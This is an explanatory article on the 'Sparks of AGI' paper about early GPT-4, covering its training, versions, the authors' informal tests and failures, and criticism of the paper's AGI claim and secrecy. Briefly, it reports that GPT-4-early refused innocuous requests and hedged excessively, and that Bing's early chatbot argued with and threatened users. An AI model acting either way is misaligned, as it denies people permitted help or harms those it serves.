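# The "Sparks of AGI" Paper on Early GPT-4 and the Claim That Safety Training Weakened the Released Model

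## How GPT-4 was trained and which versions people tested

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. GPT-4 could also take in images. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 and sold access through its chatbot, ChatGPT, and through a programming interface (API) that lets developers send requests to the model from their own software.

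In the same month, fourteen researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4" (the Sparks paper). They had tested an unreleased version and wrote that it could be seen as an early, incomplete artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means an AI that can handle the range of mental tasks people can, and there is no agreed test for it. A remark by the lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, then contributed to a second claim that safety training had made the public model less capable than the one his team had tried.

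Both claims depend on which version of GPT-4 a person means. OpenAI kept changing the model's behaviour through further training, so people comparing their experiences of "GPT-4" had often used different models. OpenAI has also published little about how it built any of them. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names two stages, next-word training and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but gives no further details about the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety.

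### Next-word training

In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes a very large collection of documents. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or part of a word). The training program then computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection. The network is given no rules of grammar or chemistry, but it learns regularities of both because the next token in a sentence or a reaction equation depends on them.

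OpenAI drew the training documents from public sources such as the internet and from licensed collections, and the great majority date from before September 2021. To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI fitted a curve of the form $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, where $C$ is computing power and $c$ is a floor that more computing does not remove. The prediction was accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often the model would pass a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. But OpenAI concedes that some abilities remain hard to predict, and nobody can tell from a loss figure whether a model can explain a joke or find a proof, so people had to test GPT-4 to find out.

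This stage produces the base model, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the release. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with the answer or with four more questions in the same style, as in an exam paper. This makes its abilities hard to use, and OpenAI found that outside experts who were testing it for dangers had trouble using it effectively. Testers therefore often put a few solved examples before the question (few-shot prompting), which makes another solution the most likely continuation.

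Even the base model had some safety measures. Before training it, OpenAI used classifiers and word lists to find and remove documents with inappropriate erotic content.

### Fine-tuning and human feedback

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished base model behaves. OpenAI's account of it in the system card has three steps.

After pre-training, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are responses that human trainers write to show how the model should answer particular requests. This step works much like pre-training but uses far less text, chosen more selectively. Afterwards, the model answers when someone asks it something.

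Next, trainers look at several outputs for the same request and rank them from best to worst. OpenAI uses the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the usual version of the method, the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

$P(A \text{ over } B) = 1 / (1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$

If the scores are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of picking A. That rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two.

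The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model in small steps towards answers that score highly. The reward model stands in for the human raters, so no one has to read each answer, but it is an imperfect substitute. If raters tend to like a confident tone, for example, training can reinforce that tone as well as correctness.

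Safety training, the part of fine-tuning meant to stop harmful answers, was spread across these steps, so OpenAI could not have left it out and kept the rest unchanged. OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals of certain classes of request, and their judgements went into the same kind of ranking data that taught the model to be useful. It added machine-written examples of the desired style of refusal to the demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, it included requests for harmful material and used an automatic, rule-based reward for handling them properly. OpenAI rewrote some of the ranking data because it conflicted with this rule-based reward.

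The released model might do worse than the base model at some task because it learned to refuse too readily, or because it learned a writing style that raters like but that suits the task badly. Training it to maximize a learned reward score could also have side effects, even without any safety data. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all these. Isolating the effect of safety training would require two copies of GPT-4 with the same instruction-following training but different safety data, and OpenAI has not released such a pair.

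### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to give different models the same test. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Contamination means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

OpenAI discovered that GPT-4's training data included portions of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, so it dropped that benchmark from its results. The training data also included a minority of the questions on the professional and academic exams OpenAI used to test the model. For each exam, OpenAI computed a second score without those questions and reported the lower of the two. Outsiders cannot repeat these checks because OpenAI keeps the training data secret. Their best option is to write new questions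 or use ones published after September 2021, though the training data may include some of the published ones because it contains a small amount of later material.

OpenAI's own headline scores for GPT-4 come from two versions of the model. OpenAI gave the exams to the version trained with RLHF, which scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It ran the standard benchmarks on the base model, which scored 86.4% on MMLU.

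### The versions

At least six things have gone by the name GPT-4 in the argument over the Sparks paper.

| Version | Date | Who had access | Known fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Training finished August 2022 | OpenAI and some of its outside testers | None |
| GPT-4-early | In use during the testing that began in August 2022; exact date unpublished | OpenAI and its outside testers | Instruction-following, with minimal safety measures |
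| Microsoft's early version (text only) | Some months before March 2023 | Researchers at Microsoft, including the Sparks authors | Unknown, as is its relation to GPT-4-early |
| The model inside Bing | Public preview from 7 February 2023 | People on Microsoft's waiting list, later the general public | Microsoft's own adaptation of GPT-4; details unpublished |
| Released GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT subscribers and API developers | Full RLHF, including safety training |
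| Later snapshots | June 2023 to April 2024 | API developers | Further changes; details mostly unpublished |

The dates in the table simplify what happened, because some people used GPT-4 before its training had officially ended. One of OpenAI's original funders, writing for the venture capital firm Greylock, recalls asking it for a lightbulb joke in July 2022. That fits with a brief mention in the system card of safety tests on earlier checkpoints, which are saved intermediate states of a training run. In August OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education to look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. They tested several early versions and then models with some of the planned safety measures in place.

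OpenAI named two of the versions in this series. GPT-4-early was fine-tuned to follow instructions, and "GPT-4-launch", as the system card calls it, is the released GPT-4. No other pair comes closer to a comparison with and without safety training, but this one doesn't isolate the effect of that training. OpenAI says the launch version was trained further for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. GPT-4-early was also already somewhat cautious, as OpenAI reports that it refused innocuous requests and hedged excessively.

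It is unknown how the early version Microsoft used relates to GPT-4-early. In an episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast with Bubeck as the guest, the host mentions only that some people at the company had early access to GPT-4 "in recent months". They may have used the same model, an older one with less fine-tuning, or a series of models that OpenAI replaced as work went on. A measurement made on GPT-4-early is therefore at best indirect evidence about the model in the Sparks paper.

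The public first used a version of GPT-4 through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft tried out a chatbot based on an early GPT-4 in late 2022 and opened the preview of Bing's chat mode five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The chatbot combined this model, which Microsoft called Prometheus, with web search and hidden written instructions. In the first weeks it argued with some users and threatened others. Whatever the cause, Bing's behaviour is poor evidence about either the model tested in the Sparks paper or the one OpenAI released.

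After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI offered developers dated snapshots, which stay the same when newer versions come out. The snapshot gpt-4-0314 dates from 14 March 2023 and gpt-4-0613 from 13 June. GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper model that accepts longer texts, followed in November 2023, and its last snapshot dates from April 2024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024, is a different model despite its name.

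### The withdrawal of GPT-4

None of these versions is generally available any more. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* on 10 April 2025 that GPT-4o would fully replace GPT-4 in ChatGPT on 30 April, and that GPT-4 would stay in the API. TechRadar later reported in *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* that the model was gone.

OpenAI retired the API versions of GPT-4 in stages. On 6 June 2025 it retired the variants that could handle longer texts, according to a developer's tally in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*. The March 2023 snapshot followed on 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the June 2023 snapshot and the last GPT-4 Turbo on 23 October, and GPT-4 left the API on that October date. By November it was no longer on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown.

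Once OpenAI shuts down a model, the standard API no longer accepts requests for it. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, so a well-funded laboratory with a good reason might still get access. Anyone else who wants to rerun a published GPT-4 test can only send the prompts to a successor, which is a different model. Even before the shutdown, in the last months of service, the name "gpt-4" pointed to the June 2023 snapshot, so a researcher who used it in the summer of 2026 was not testing the model released to the public in March 2023.

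Repeated testing matters more for language models than for most software, because the same prompt can produce different answers. OpenAI attached a warning about this to some of its own example answers. A fair retest would ask each question many times and count the successes. For the released model, only people who did this before the shutdown and kept the outputs have those counts. The public never had access to the base model, GPT-4-early or Microsoft's early version, so outsiders know only what OpenAI, Microsoft's researchers and the invited testers chose to publish about them.

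## What the Sparks paper claimed and how it tested GPT-4

The Sparks paper's central claim is that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". Two more modest claims lead up to it. The paper says that GPT-4, Google's PaLM and ChatGPT (here the older model behind OpenAI's chatbot, which the team used for comparison) belong to a new group of language models that show more general intelligence than earlier AI. It also says that GPT-4 can solve new and difficult problems in fields as different as mathematics, law and psychology without special prompting, and that it often comes close to human performance.

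Sharick (2023), in *Paper Review*, a set of slides from Temple University, quotes the main qualifications behind the word "incomplete." The Sparks paper does not claim that GPT-4 is perfect at what it does, that it comes close to doing everything a person can, or that it has goals of its own. The paper defines AGI as a system with broad capabilities of intelligence, including reasoning, planning and the ability to learn from experience, all at or above human level. Yet it concedes that it is unclear how far GPT-4 can plan, and that GPT-4 arguably can't learn from experience except within a single session. By the paper's own definition, reasoning was the only one of these three abilities that GPT-4 clearly had.

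Bubeck put it more loosely in the Microsoft Research podcast of March 2023. He accepted his host's distinction between lower-case "agi", a fairly general intelligence, and capitalised "AGI", the field's long-standing goal. He said GPT-4 had reached the first and, in his view, would qualify for the second if it had memory and could learn. He didn't think a general intelligence must cope with every environment or always act optimally, because people do neither. He also thought it didn't need a body, though he knew others would disagree.

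### The 1994 definition

Because there is no agreed definition of intelligence, "Sparks of AGI" uses one that a group of psychologists published in 1994. That definition describes intelligence as a very general mental capacity that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, and learn quickly and from experience.

The team chose subjects to match this list. It used programming and mathematics to test reasoning and abstract thought, and games and tasks involving software tools to test planning, problem-solving and, to some extent, learning. It also tested how well GPT-4 understood people, reasoning that a system with human-level performance should be able to do this. A separate chapter covers GPT-4's failures of planning.

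Bubeck presented the results at MIT on 22 March 2023, according to *GPT-4* (2023), an essay on the design researcher Don Norman's website. According to MIT CSAIL's notice, *First Contact*, he would discuss whether artificial intelligence had arrived. He answered that anyone who cares about solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and reasoning about new things has "to call GPT-4 intelligent", as the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes him in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*. His list omits planning and learning from experience, two parts of the 1994 definition that GPT-4 did badly.

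### Why the team set benchmarks aside

The work began with a demonstration at Microsoft in September 2022, according to *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a This American Life radio episode with interviews of four of the paper's authors. GPT-4 answered a question from a school biology exam and then explained its answer. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, noticed how often the explanation included the word "because" and how sound the reasoning was. A limited number of employees then got access, under an agreement not to talk about it, and a small group met every Friday to compare findings.

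Some of the researchers expected to show that the model was only imitating understanding. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, compared such models to his wife, a psychologist who could keep up a mathematical conversation for a minute or two with phrases she had picked up from him. He gave up that view after many long exchanges with the model about mathematics. His change of mind is some evidence, because he knew the subject and had been looking for the point where the imitation would fail. But other people can't check a private conversation as they can a test score.

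The group had several reasons for not relying on test scores. The first was contamination. GPT-4 might have trained on the test questions, and the group couldn't rule that out without seeing OpenAI's training data. OpenAI dropped one benchmark, BIG-bench, from its own results because of contamination. BIG-bench's makers had put an identifying code in its files so that people could detect contamination by checking whether a model knew the code, and Bubeck said GPT-4 did.

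He also thought the standard benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 to reveal much. Exams for people had a different defect, because they don't test abilities that every candidate is assumed to have. A job interview, for example, doesn't test whether the applicant will remember today's work tomorrow. Many of the abilities that interested the team also involve tasks with no single right answer. Suppose a benchmark asks for a positive film review and scores GPT-4's by how closely it matches one that a person wrote. A very different review will get a low score even if it is better.

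The authors wrote their own questions, an approach they considered closer to psychology than to machine learning. They wanted tasks new and difficult enough to rule out memorisation, and they followed up on the answers to check that they were consistent and correct. They admitted that the method was "somewhat subjective and informal" and might not meet rigorous scientific standards (quoted in Velez, *An Overview of Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*), but defended it as a first step towards more formal tests.

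"Sparks of AGI" also reports results on the HumanEval benchmark and on programming problems from the practice website LeetCode. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 scored about 80% on the multiple-choice parts of the US medical licensing exam and above 70% on the multistate bar exam. By the authors' own reasoning, these results are weaker evidence than GPT-4's performance on the new tasks.

Yin Tat Lee, another co-author, spoke at a Berkeley workshop in August 2023. Carpenter (2023), in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley*, recalls him describing how the team had treated the model as an "evolving black box". If OpenAI was changing the model during the tests, any two examples in the paper may come from different versions. Carpenter, a statistician who admired GPT-4, thought after this and similar talks that the field needed much better evaluation methods.

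### Drawings, verse and a stack of eggs

Microsoft's early version of GPT-4 produced only text, so one night Bubeck asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language that mathematicians use for diagrams in their papers. The code drew a crude pink animal with an oval body and head, a mane, four rectangular legs with small squares for hooves, and a yellow triangle for a horn.

Bubeck was confident that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, because hardly anyone would use a mathematical language to draw one. But he couldn't inspect the training data to check, and his colleague Ece Kamar suspected at first that the model had memorised a drawing. The team's follow-up test is better evidence against memorisation. They deleted the horn from the code, turned the unicorn to face the other way, gave GPT-4 the edited code in a new session, and asked it to put the horn back. It put the horn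 on the head. A memorised drawing would have been of little use because the coordinates had changed, so the model had to work out where the head was from the remaining shapes.

Bubeck took this to mean that GPT-4 had the concept of a unicorn, including how its parts fit together. He contrasted it with older image-recognition programs, which could label a cat correctly and then fail when someone changed the picture very slightly. The team also had GPT-4 draw a person out of the letters Y, O and H, again so that copying a stock picture wouldn't be enough. Bubeck kept asking for unicorns as OpenAI changed the model, and the later drawings started the argument about safety training.

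Another well-known test asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with a rhyme in every line. Wollowski (2024), in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of course slides, includes the request. The usual proof goes back to Euclid. Take any finite list of primes $p_1, \dots, p_n$, multiply them together and add one:

$N = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + 1$

Dividing $N$ by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. But $N$ must have at least one prime factor, so the list is missing a prime. Therefore, no finite list can contain every prime.

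GPT-4 wrote a proof in verse that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is in many textbooks and almost certainly appeared many times in the training data, so the poem doesn't show much about whether GPT-4 could find a proof itself. "Sparks of AGI" presented the poem as evidence that GPT-4 could combine skills from separate fields. Other tasks of this kind included writing a program to make random pictures in the style of Kandinsky and a letter from Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president.

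The egg problem was closer to everyday reasoning. Bubeck asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. GPT-4 said to put the book at the bottom and arrange the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight, then add the closed laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, point up. ChatGPT said to balance the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail.

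Bubeck read out that part of ChatGPT's answer on the radio, and it sounds hopeless. The whole answer, which is in Wollowski's slides, is a little better. It begins with a warning that the stack would be difficult to build and that the book and the laptop would probably damage the eggs, and it ends with a caveat that the result might not be very stable. ChatGPT made some correct statements about weight and fragility but couldn't use them in its plan. GPT-4's plan is still far better, because the order of the objects makes physical sense.

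### Programming interviews

The team gave GPT-4 mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. Bubeck said it passed them all and outscored every human user of the practice website on the Amazon interview.

Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire GPT-4 as an engineer, because interviews for such jobs assume a candidate with a human memory. "Sparks of AGI" is bolder. In a passage that Sharick quotes, it asks whether one can reasonably say that a system that passes these exams "is not really intelligent". Bubeck's warning weakens that argument, because solving short problems is a sign that a person has other abilities the job requires, and nobody had shown that the same was true of GPT-4.

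In its more detailed discussion of programming, "Sparks of AGI" compares GPT-4 favorably with the average software engineer only for short, focused programs that needed nothing beyond public libraries. It also reports that GPT-4 sometimes wrote code that didn't run, or that ran but didn't do what the user had asked.

### Beliefs and social advice

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether a child understands that other people can be wrong about the world. This understanding is part of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Peter Lee tried one of these stories on GPT-4. In it, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. Lee asked GPT-4 what everyone thinks when both come back.

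GPT-4 answered that John would think the cat was in the basket, where he had left it, and that Mark would think it was in the box. It added that the cat would also think it was in the box, and that the box and the basket would think nothing because they are not sentient. Lee told the programme that the answer delighted and disturbed him, though he still wouldn't say that the model truly understood.

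The cat story is weak evidence on its own, because stories with this plot are common in psychology and a model could have learned the usual answer. For the paper, the team changed the details of the standard story so that GPT-4 would have to follow who had seen what. They also used more realistic scenes with several people and asked how different actions would affect each person's state of mind. They concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind and handled such scenes with more nuance than ChatGPT. As Velez notes, they acknowledged that their tests were not comprehensive and left out gestures and other non-verbal signals.

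Bubeck went further in the podcast, saying that he couldn't really distinguish GPT-4 from an adult, while a recent paper had put ChatGPT at about the level of a seven-year-old. As an example, he described an argument with his wife in which he hadn't understood what she wanted from him. He explained the situation to GPT-4 and asked what he should do. He found the advice so detailed and thoughtful that he felt he had learned something.

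That is a reasonable test of whether the advice was useful to him, but a poor test of whether GPT-4 had worked out what his wife was thinking. The model had only his side of the story, and there was no correct answer to check its response against. It could also have drawn on the many books and websites that give advice to couples. The false-belief stories are less lifelike, but they have correct answers, so GPT-4 could fail them.

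### Invented tools

A language model can use other software if a program passes messages between them. The user describes the available functions in ordinary words. For example, CALC followed by an expression might return its value, and SEARCH followed by a question might return web results. When the model writes one of these commands, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

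Bubeck said that GPT-4 could do this even with tools he had just made up. He would describe an API and set a problem, and GPT-4 would solve it by calling the API's functions. If that is right, GPT-4 had learned something new from a description a few lines long, which would count as learning quickly under the 1994 definition.

The paper's examples show the limits of GPT-4's tool use. GPT-4 could choose between several tools, use them in a sensible order and interpret what they returned. But the prompt had to tell it that tools were available, and it sometimes used them unnecessarily, as when it searched the web for the capital of France. In another test, the team gave it functions that worked backwards, including one that joined two pieces of text in reverse, and GPT-4 called them as if they were the ordinary versions. With help it could correct mistakes of this kind, so it was able to follow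 the unusual descriptions.

The team also tried tasks in which GPT-4 had to act on its surroundings through text. GPT-4 explored the rooms of a text-based game and afterwards drew an accurate map of them. It also gave instructions for dealing with a real kitchen leak, which one of the authors carried out. The team ran very few of these real-world trials and drew no firm conclusion from them.

### The failures

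GPT-4's most basic failure was in arithmetic. The team asked it to evaluate expressions such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, and it often got them wrong when it had to answer in one go. When the prompt told it to write down the intermediate steps first, its accuracy rose to 100% for numbers from 1 to 40 and to 90% for numbers from 1 to 200.

Writing out the steps helps because the model does a limited amount of computation for each token and can't make a private note and come back to it. To answer 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 at once, it has to do two multiplications and an addition before it writes the first digit. If it first writes that 116 × 114 is 13,224 and that 178 × 157 is 27,946, it only has to add two numbers already in the text to get 41,170. Loeber ran a separate test on a public version of GPT-4 for *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* and found that accuracy fell from 95% for the product of two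 numbers under 100 to 30% for three numbers and 5% for four.

Counting caused similar trouble. For example, the team asked GPT-4 how many primes there are between 150 and 250. There are 18, but most people would have to list them to find the answer.

Bubeck's favourite example of failure was a puzzle in which GPT-4 had to change one digit of an equation to get a different result. In the podcast he used 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 but didn't specify a target. If the target were 602, the solution would be to change the 3 to a 5, which raises the first product from 21 to 35 and leaves the second at 567. Changing the 7 instead wouldn't work because 35 isn't a multiple of 3. Changing the 21 or the 27 wouldn't work either, because the second product would have to be 581, which isn't a multiple of either number.

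To find this, a person tries several changes and rejects most of them before answering. By Bubeck's account, GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and said changing it would work. That mistake was then part of the text the model was continuing, and the model made more mistakes to justify it.

At MIT, Bubeck used a simpler version, in which GPT-4 had to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 to make 106. Changing the 4 to a 6 solves it. GPT-4 gave a clearly wrong answer, and Newport quotes Bubeck as saying that "the arithmetic is shaky". Shaky arithmetic is a different explanation from a lack of planning, and the puzzle can't distinguish between them, since a model might search sensibly and still multiply badly.

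A poem test avoids this problem because it needs no arithmetic. The team asked for a short poem whose last line has the words of the first in reverse order and still makes sense. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which forced it to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". A poet would look for a reversible line before writing anything else. The team explained that GPT-4 relies on a "local and greedy process of generating the next word", according to an article by Newport reposted on nhac.vn as *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*. Greedy here means that the model picks what looks best at each step without accounting for later steps.

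"Sparks of AGI" used such cases to distinguish incremental tasks from discontinuous ones. In an incremental task, such as long multiplication, each word or sentence can bring the writer closer to the solution. A discontinuous task needs an idea that arrives all at once, and the authors thought that telling the model to work step by step would not always help. The boundary between the two is not always clear, because someone could turn the digit puzzle into a long incremental task by writing out every possible change and checking each one.

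In advanced mathematics, GPT-4 could answer difficult high-school competition questions and often chose a good route to the solution. On one problem about a changing population, its argument was mostly sound, whereas ChatGPT failed in several independent attempts. But GPT-4 made frequent slips in routine calculation and checked its own work poorly. When the researchers pointed out an error, the conversation often grew less coherent and GPT-4 contradicted itself. The Sparks paper judged GPT-4 to be far from expert level and unable to do mathematical research. It suggested that the ability to produce new knowledge, such as a new theorem, might be the only real test of understanding.

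Regardless of a task's difficulty, GPT-4 began each session with no memory of earlier ones, and only retraining could teach it something permanently. A user could explain an invented API and the model would use it, but the user would have to explain it again in the next session.

GPT-4 also made things up. When the team asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it confidently answered gate C2. Bubeck said the restaurant is at B3. He distinguished this error from adding details to a summary that aren't in the original text. A second session of GPT-4 could catch those details by comparing the two texts, and he expected researchers to solve that problem soon. Invented facts about the world can't be checked this way because there is no original text, and he said nobody yet knew how to prevent them.

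### Bubeck's two explanations

Bubeck attributed GPT-4's abilities to the variety of its training data. A neural network becomes good at prediction by finding structure in its data. Networks that learn to classify photographs, for example, develop edge detectors in their first layers without being told to, because edges help to describe almost any image. Bubeck argued that OpenAI's text collection was so large and varied that the only structure common to all of it was intelligence. To predict text about everything, he argued, the network had to develop general abilities that it could combine for a particular task.

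He supported this with a Microsoft project from the previous year, which he called Lego. As he described it, one network trains only on systems of linear equations with three unknowns, while another trains on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first fails on systems with four or five unknowns, but the second can still solve them. Bubeck thought the second network succeeded because the varied text had forced it to find more general principles, not because it had simply read an encyclopedia article on linear equations.

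The experiment shows that unrelated text can help a small network to generalise. It doesn't establish that the same process produced everything the team saw in GPT-4, and Bubeck called his account only "a reasonable hypothesis". His account also doesn't explain why GPT-4 could solve competition problems but fail at sums.

He explained this by the way the model writes. It produces one word after another and can't go back to revise, so it can't try out a plan and then drop it. This explanation fits the poem and the digit puzzle well, as well as the improvement in arithmetic when GPT-4 wrote out its steps. It fits the McDonald's example less well, because planning can't supply a missing fact.

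The two explanations are compatible, because one concerns how the model learns and the other how it produces an answer. Bubeck thought next-word prediction might be a perfectly good way to train an intelligent system, but that the system would need something more when generating text. "Sparks of AGI" lists some possible additions, including long-term memory, outside tools and a slower, deliberative process to oversee the fast word prediction. It leaves open whether a larger model with more data would overcome the problems without these additions.

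## Objections to the word AGI, the secret model and the chosen examples

The day after the Sparks paper came out, the scientist and author Gary Marcus called it a press release "masquerading as science". He said the paper's central sentence would never survive serious peer review, because readers could interpret it however they liked. He asked whether a calculator would count as an early and incomplete AGI, or Siri, or Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions.

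### Whether the claim could be false

Marcus's examples work well against that one sentence, since a calculator does a small part of what an AGI would do and so could also be called an "incomplete" one. They work less well against the claim as a whole, because Bubeck's team also said that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in many unrelated fields without special prompting, which neither a calculator nor Eliza could do. This part of the claim would have been false if GPT-4 had failed at everything except programming.

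But the team never specified how many fields a system must cover, or how well and how reliably, to count as an early AGI. Two people could therefore accept every result in the paper, including the bad arithmetic and missing memory, and still disagree about whether GPT-4 qualifies. Further tests of GPT-4 would not settle their disagreement.

Bubeck partly conceded this. In the Microsoft Research podcast he said that intelligence is very hard to define, although people recognise it when they see it. He hoped GPT-4 would help define it, because scientists had previously had only natural intelligence to study and now had a second example. This is circular as a defence of the paper's title, because GPT-4 can be a second example only if it is already intelligent. He also said that proving a theorem people don't know how to prove would leave no ambiguity, but that GPT-4 couldn't do this.

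A better reply is that the sceptics have no fixed threshold either. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes this case. People used the word "intelligent" long before computers existed, and now have to decide how far it extends. They could agree to exclude GPT because it has no body, lacks long-term memory or runs on silicon, but in practice they raise the threshold whenever a machine reaches it. That is a fair complaint about some critics, though it does little to support the Sparks paper. If the meaning of "intelligent" is a convention, then "GPT-4 is an early AGI" is partly a proposal about how to use a word, and experiments can't confirm that part of the claim.

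### The source of the 1994 definition

The paper at first had one explicit standard, the 1994 definition of intelligence, which soon drew criticism. In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2023) traced the citation to an editorial by Linda Gottfredson, with 52 signatories, that the *Wall Street Journal* had published on 13 December 1994. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. The editorial was a response to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray.

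*The Bell Curve* argues, among other things, that racial groups differ in intelligence and that the differences are mostly genetic. The editorial, which Bender had expected to dispute the book, defended intelligence testing. One of its numbered points was that the tests are not culturally biased against Black Americans.

In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their book, Bender and Hanna (2025) add that they told Bubeck what the editorial contained. They write that, to his credit, he and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition.

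Bender and Hanna also argue that the whole idea of general intelligence comes from this history, and that Bubeck's team "had no other source to cite". The second claim is hard to accept, because *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists many other works on intelligence by psychologists and computer scientists alongside a 1997 reprint of the editorial. The editorial's view of race also doesn't make its list of abilities wrong, since most people would expect an intelligent system to reason, plan and learn from experience.

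The team had picked its test subjects to match the 1994 list, though, so removing the list left the paper with less explanation of why those subjects, taken together, should amount to general intelligence. Bender and Hanna complain that the remaining definition was preliminary and had no references to psychology or cognitive neuroscience. They are right on this narrower point, and it strengthens Marcus's objection.

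### A model that outsiders couldn't examine

Marcus objected more to the secrecy than to the word AGI. He asked readers to imagine that an unknown crank sent them the output of a marvellous program, refused to say how it worked, and wanted scientific credit. They would stop reading, and he didn't see why two companies should get better treatment when they had kept their model's architecture and training data to themselves. Companies may keep trade secrets, as Coca-Cola does with its formula, but these two were presenting their model as a contribution to science.

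He also passed on a worry from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. A later version may have trained on any new question a researcher sends to the model, so the researcher may be able to use each question only once. Davis thought this would destroy outsiders' ability to test how well the models handle new cases.

OpenAI replied in its technical report that it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details privately with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This would not have helped other readers check the Sparks paper.

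There is a stronger defence, which is that people can study behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it. Psychologists do this all the time. The paper printed a great many of GPT-4's answers, and anyone could judge those. Readers on an online forum went through one of its mathematical proofs, for example, which concerned a function $g$ and pairs of numbers with $g(x) + g(y) \le 2xy$. In the case where $g(x) > x^2$, GPT-4 asserted that $g(y) < y^2$ and gave hardly any reason. One reader called the step nonsense. Another supplied the missing line: if $g(y)$ were at least $y^2$, then

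$g(x) + g(y) > x^2 + y^2 \ge 2xy$

because $(x - y)^2$ is never negative, and this contradicts the assumption. The first reader then changed the verdict from incorrect to incomplete.

The readers in this exchange could confirm that the step was true, but this kind of checking couldn't show whether GPT-4 had some way of deriving it or had just written a line that looked right there. The psychologist Alison Gopnik expressed a similar doubt in a *New York Times* story reprinted by the San Juan Daily Star. She thought GPT-4 was powerful but that it was unclear whether anything like human reasoning produced its text.

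The secrecy matters more for some claims than for others. Once OpenAI had released GPT-4, outsiders could test whether it wrote decent short programs. But if they got a worse answer than the one in the paper, they couldn't tell whether the team had been lucky or OpenAI had changed the model. They would also have needed the training data to show that GPT-4 had worked something out instead of remembering it.

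### Examples chosen by Microsoft's own staff

Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and was building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. In a tweet about the paper, Bubeck said that his team had got early access for its work on Bing. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *Times* that "Sparks of AGI" was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", and he pointed to the authors' admission that their approach was subjective and informal. Bubeck and Peter Lee strengthened this criticism when they explained that they had been unsure how to describe what they saw and had settled on the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

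A financial interest doesn't make a result false. The greater difficulty is that the team chose which examples to print, and readers can't see how many attempts lay behind each one. Suppose a model succeeds at some task one time in ten. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$1 - 0.9^n$

and for twenty attempts that comes to 88%. Someone who plays with the model for an evening will probably see it succeed, and the printed success will look exactly like one from a model that never fails.

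The team's defence was that it had expected the opposite result. Lee said he began "very skeptical", according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft's 'General Artificial Intelligence' Claims Spark Debate*, and moved on to frustration, annoyance and perhaps fear as he failed to see where the model's abilities came from. Bubeck said in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning* that GPT-4 could do many, if not most, of the things he had thought it couldn't. The paper also gives a lot of space to failures, such as the ungrammatical "Crowd the across voice his heard I", which a sales pitch would have left out.

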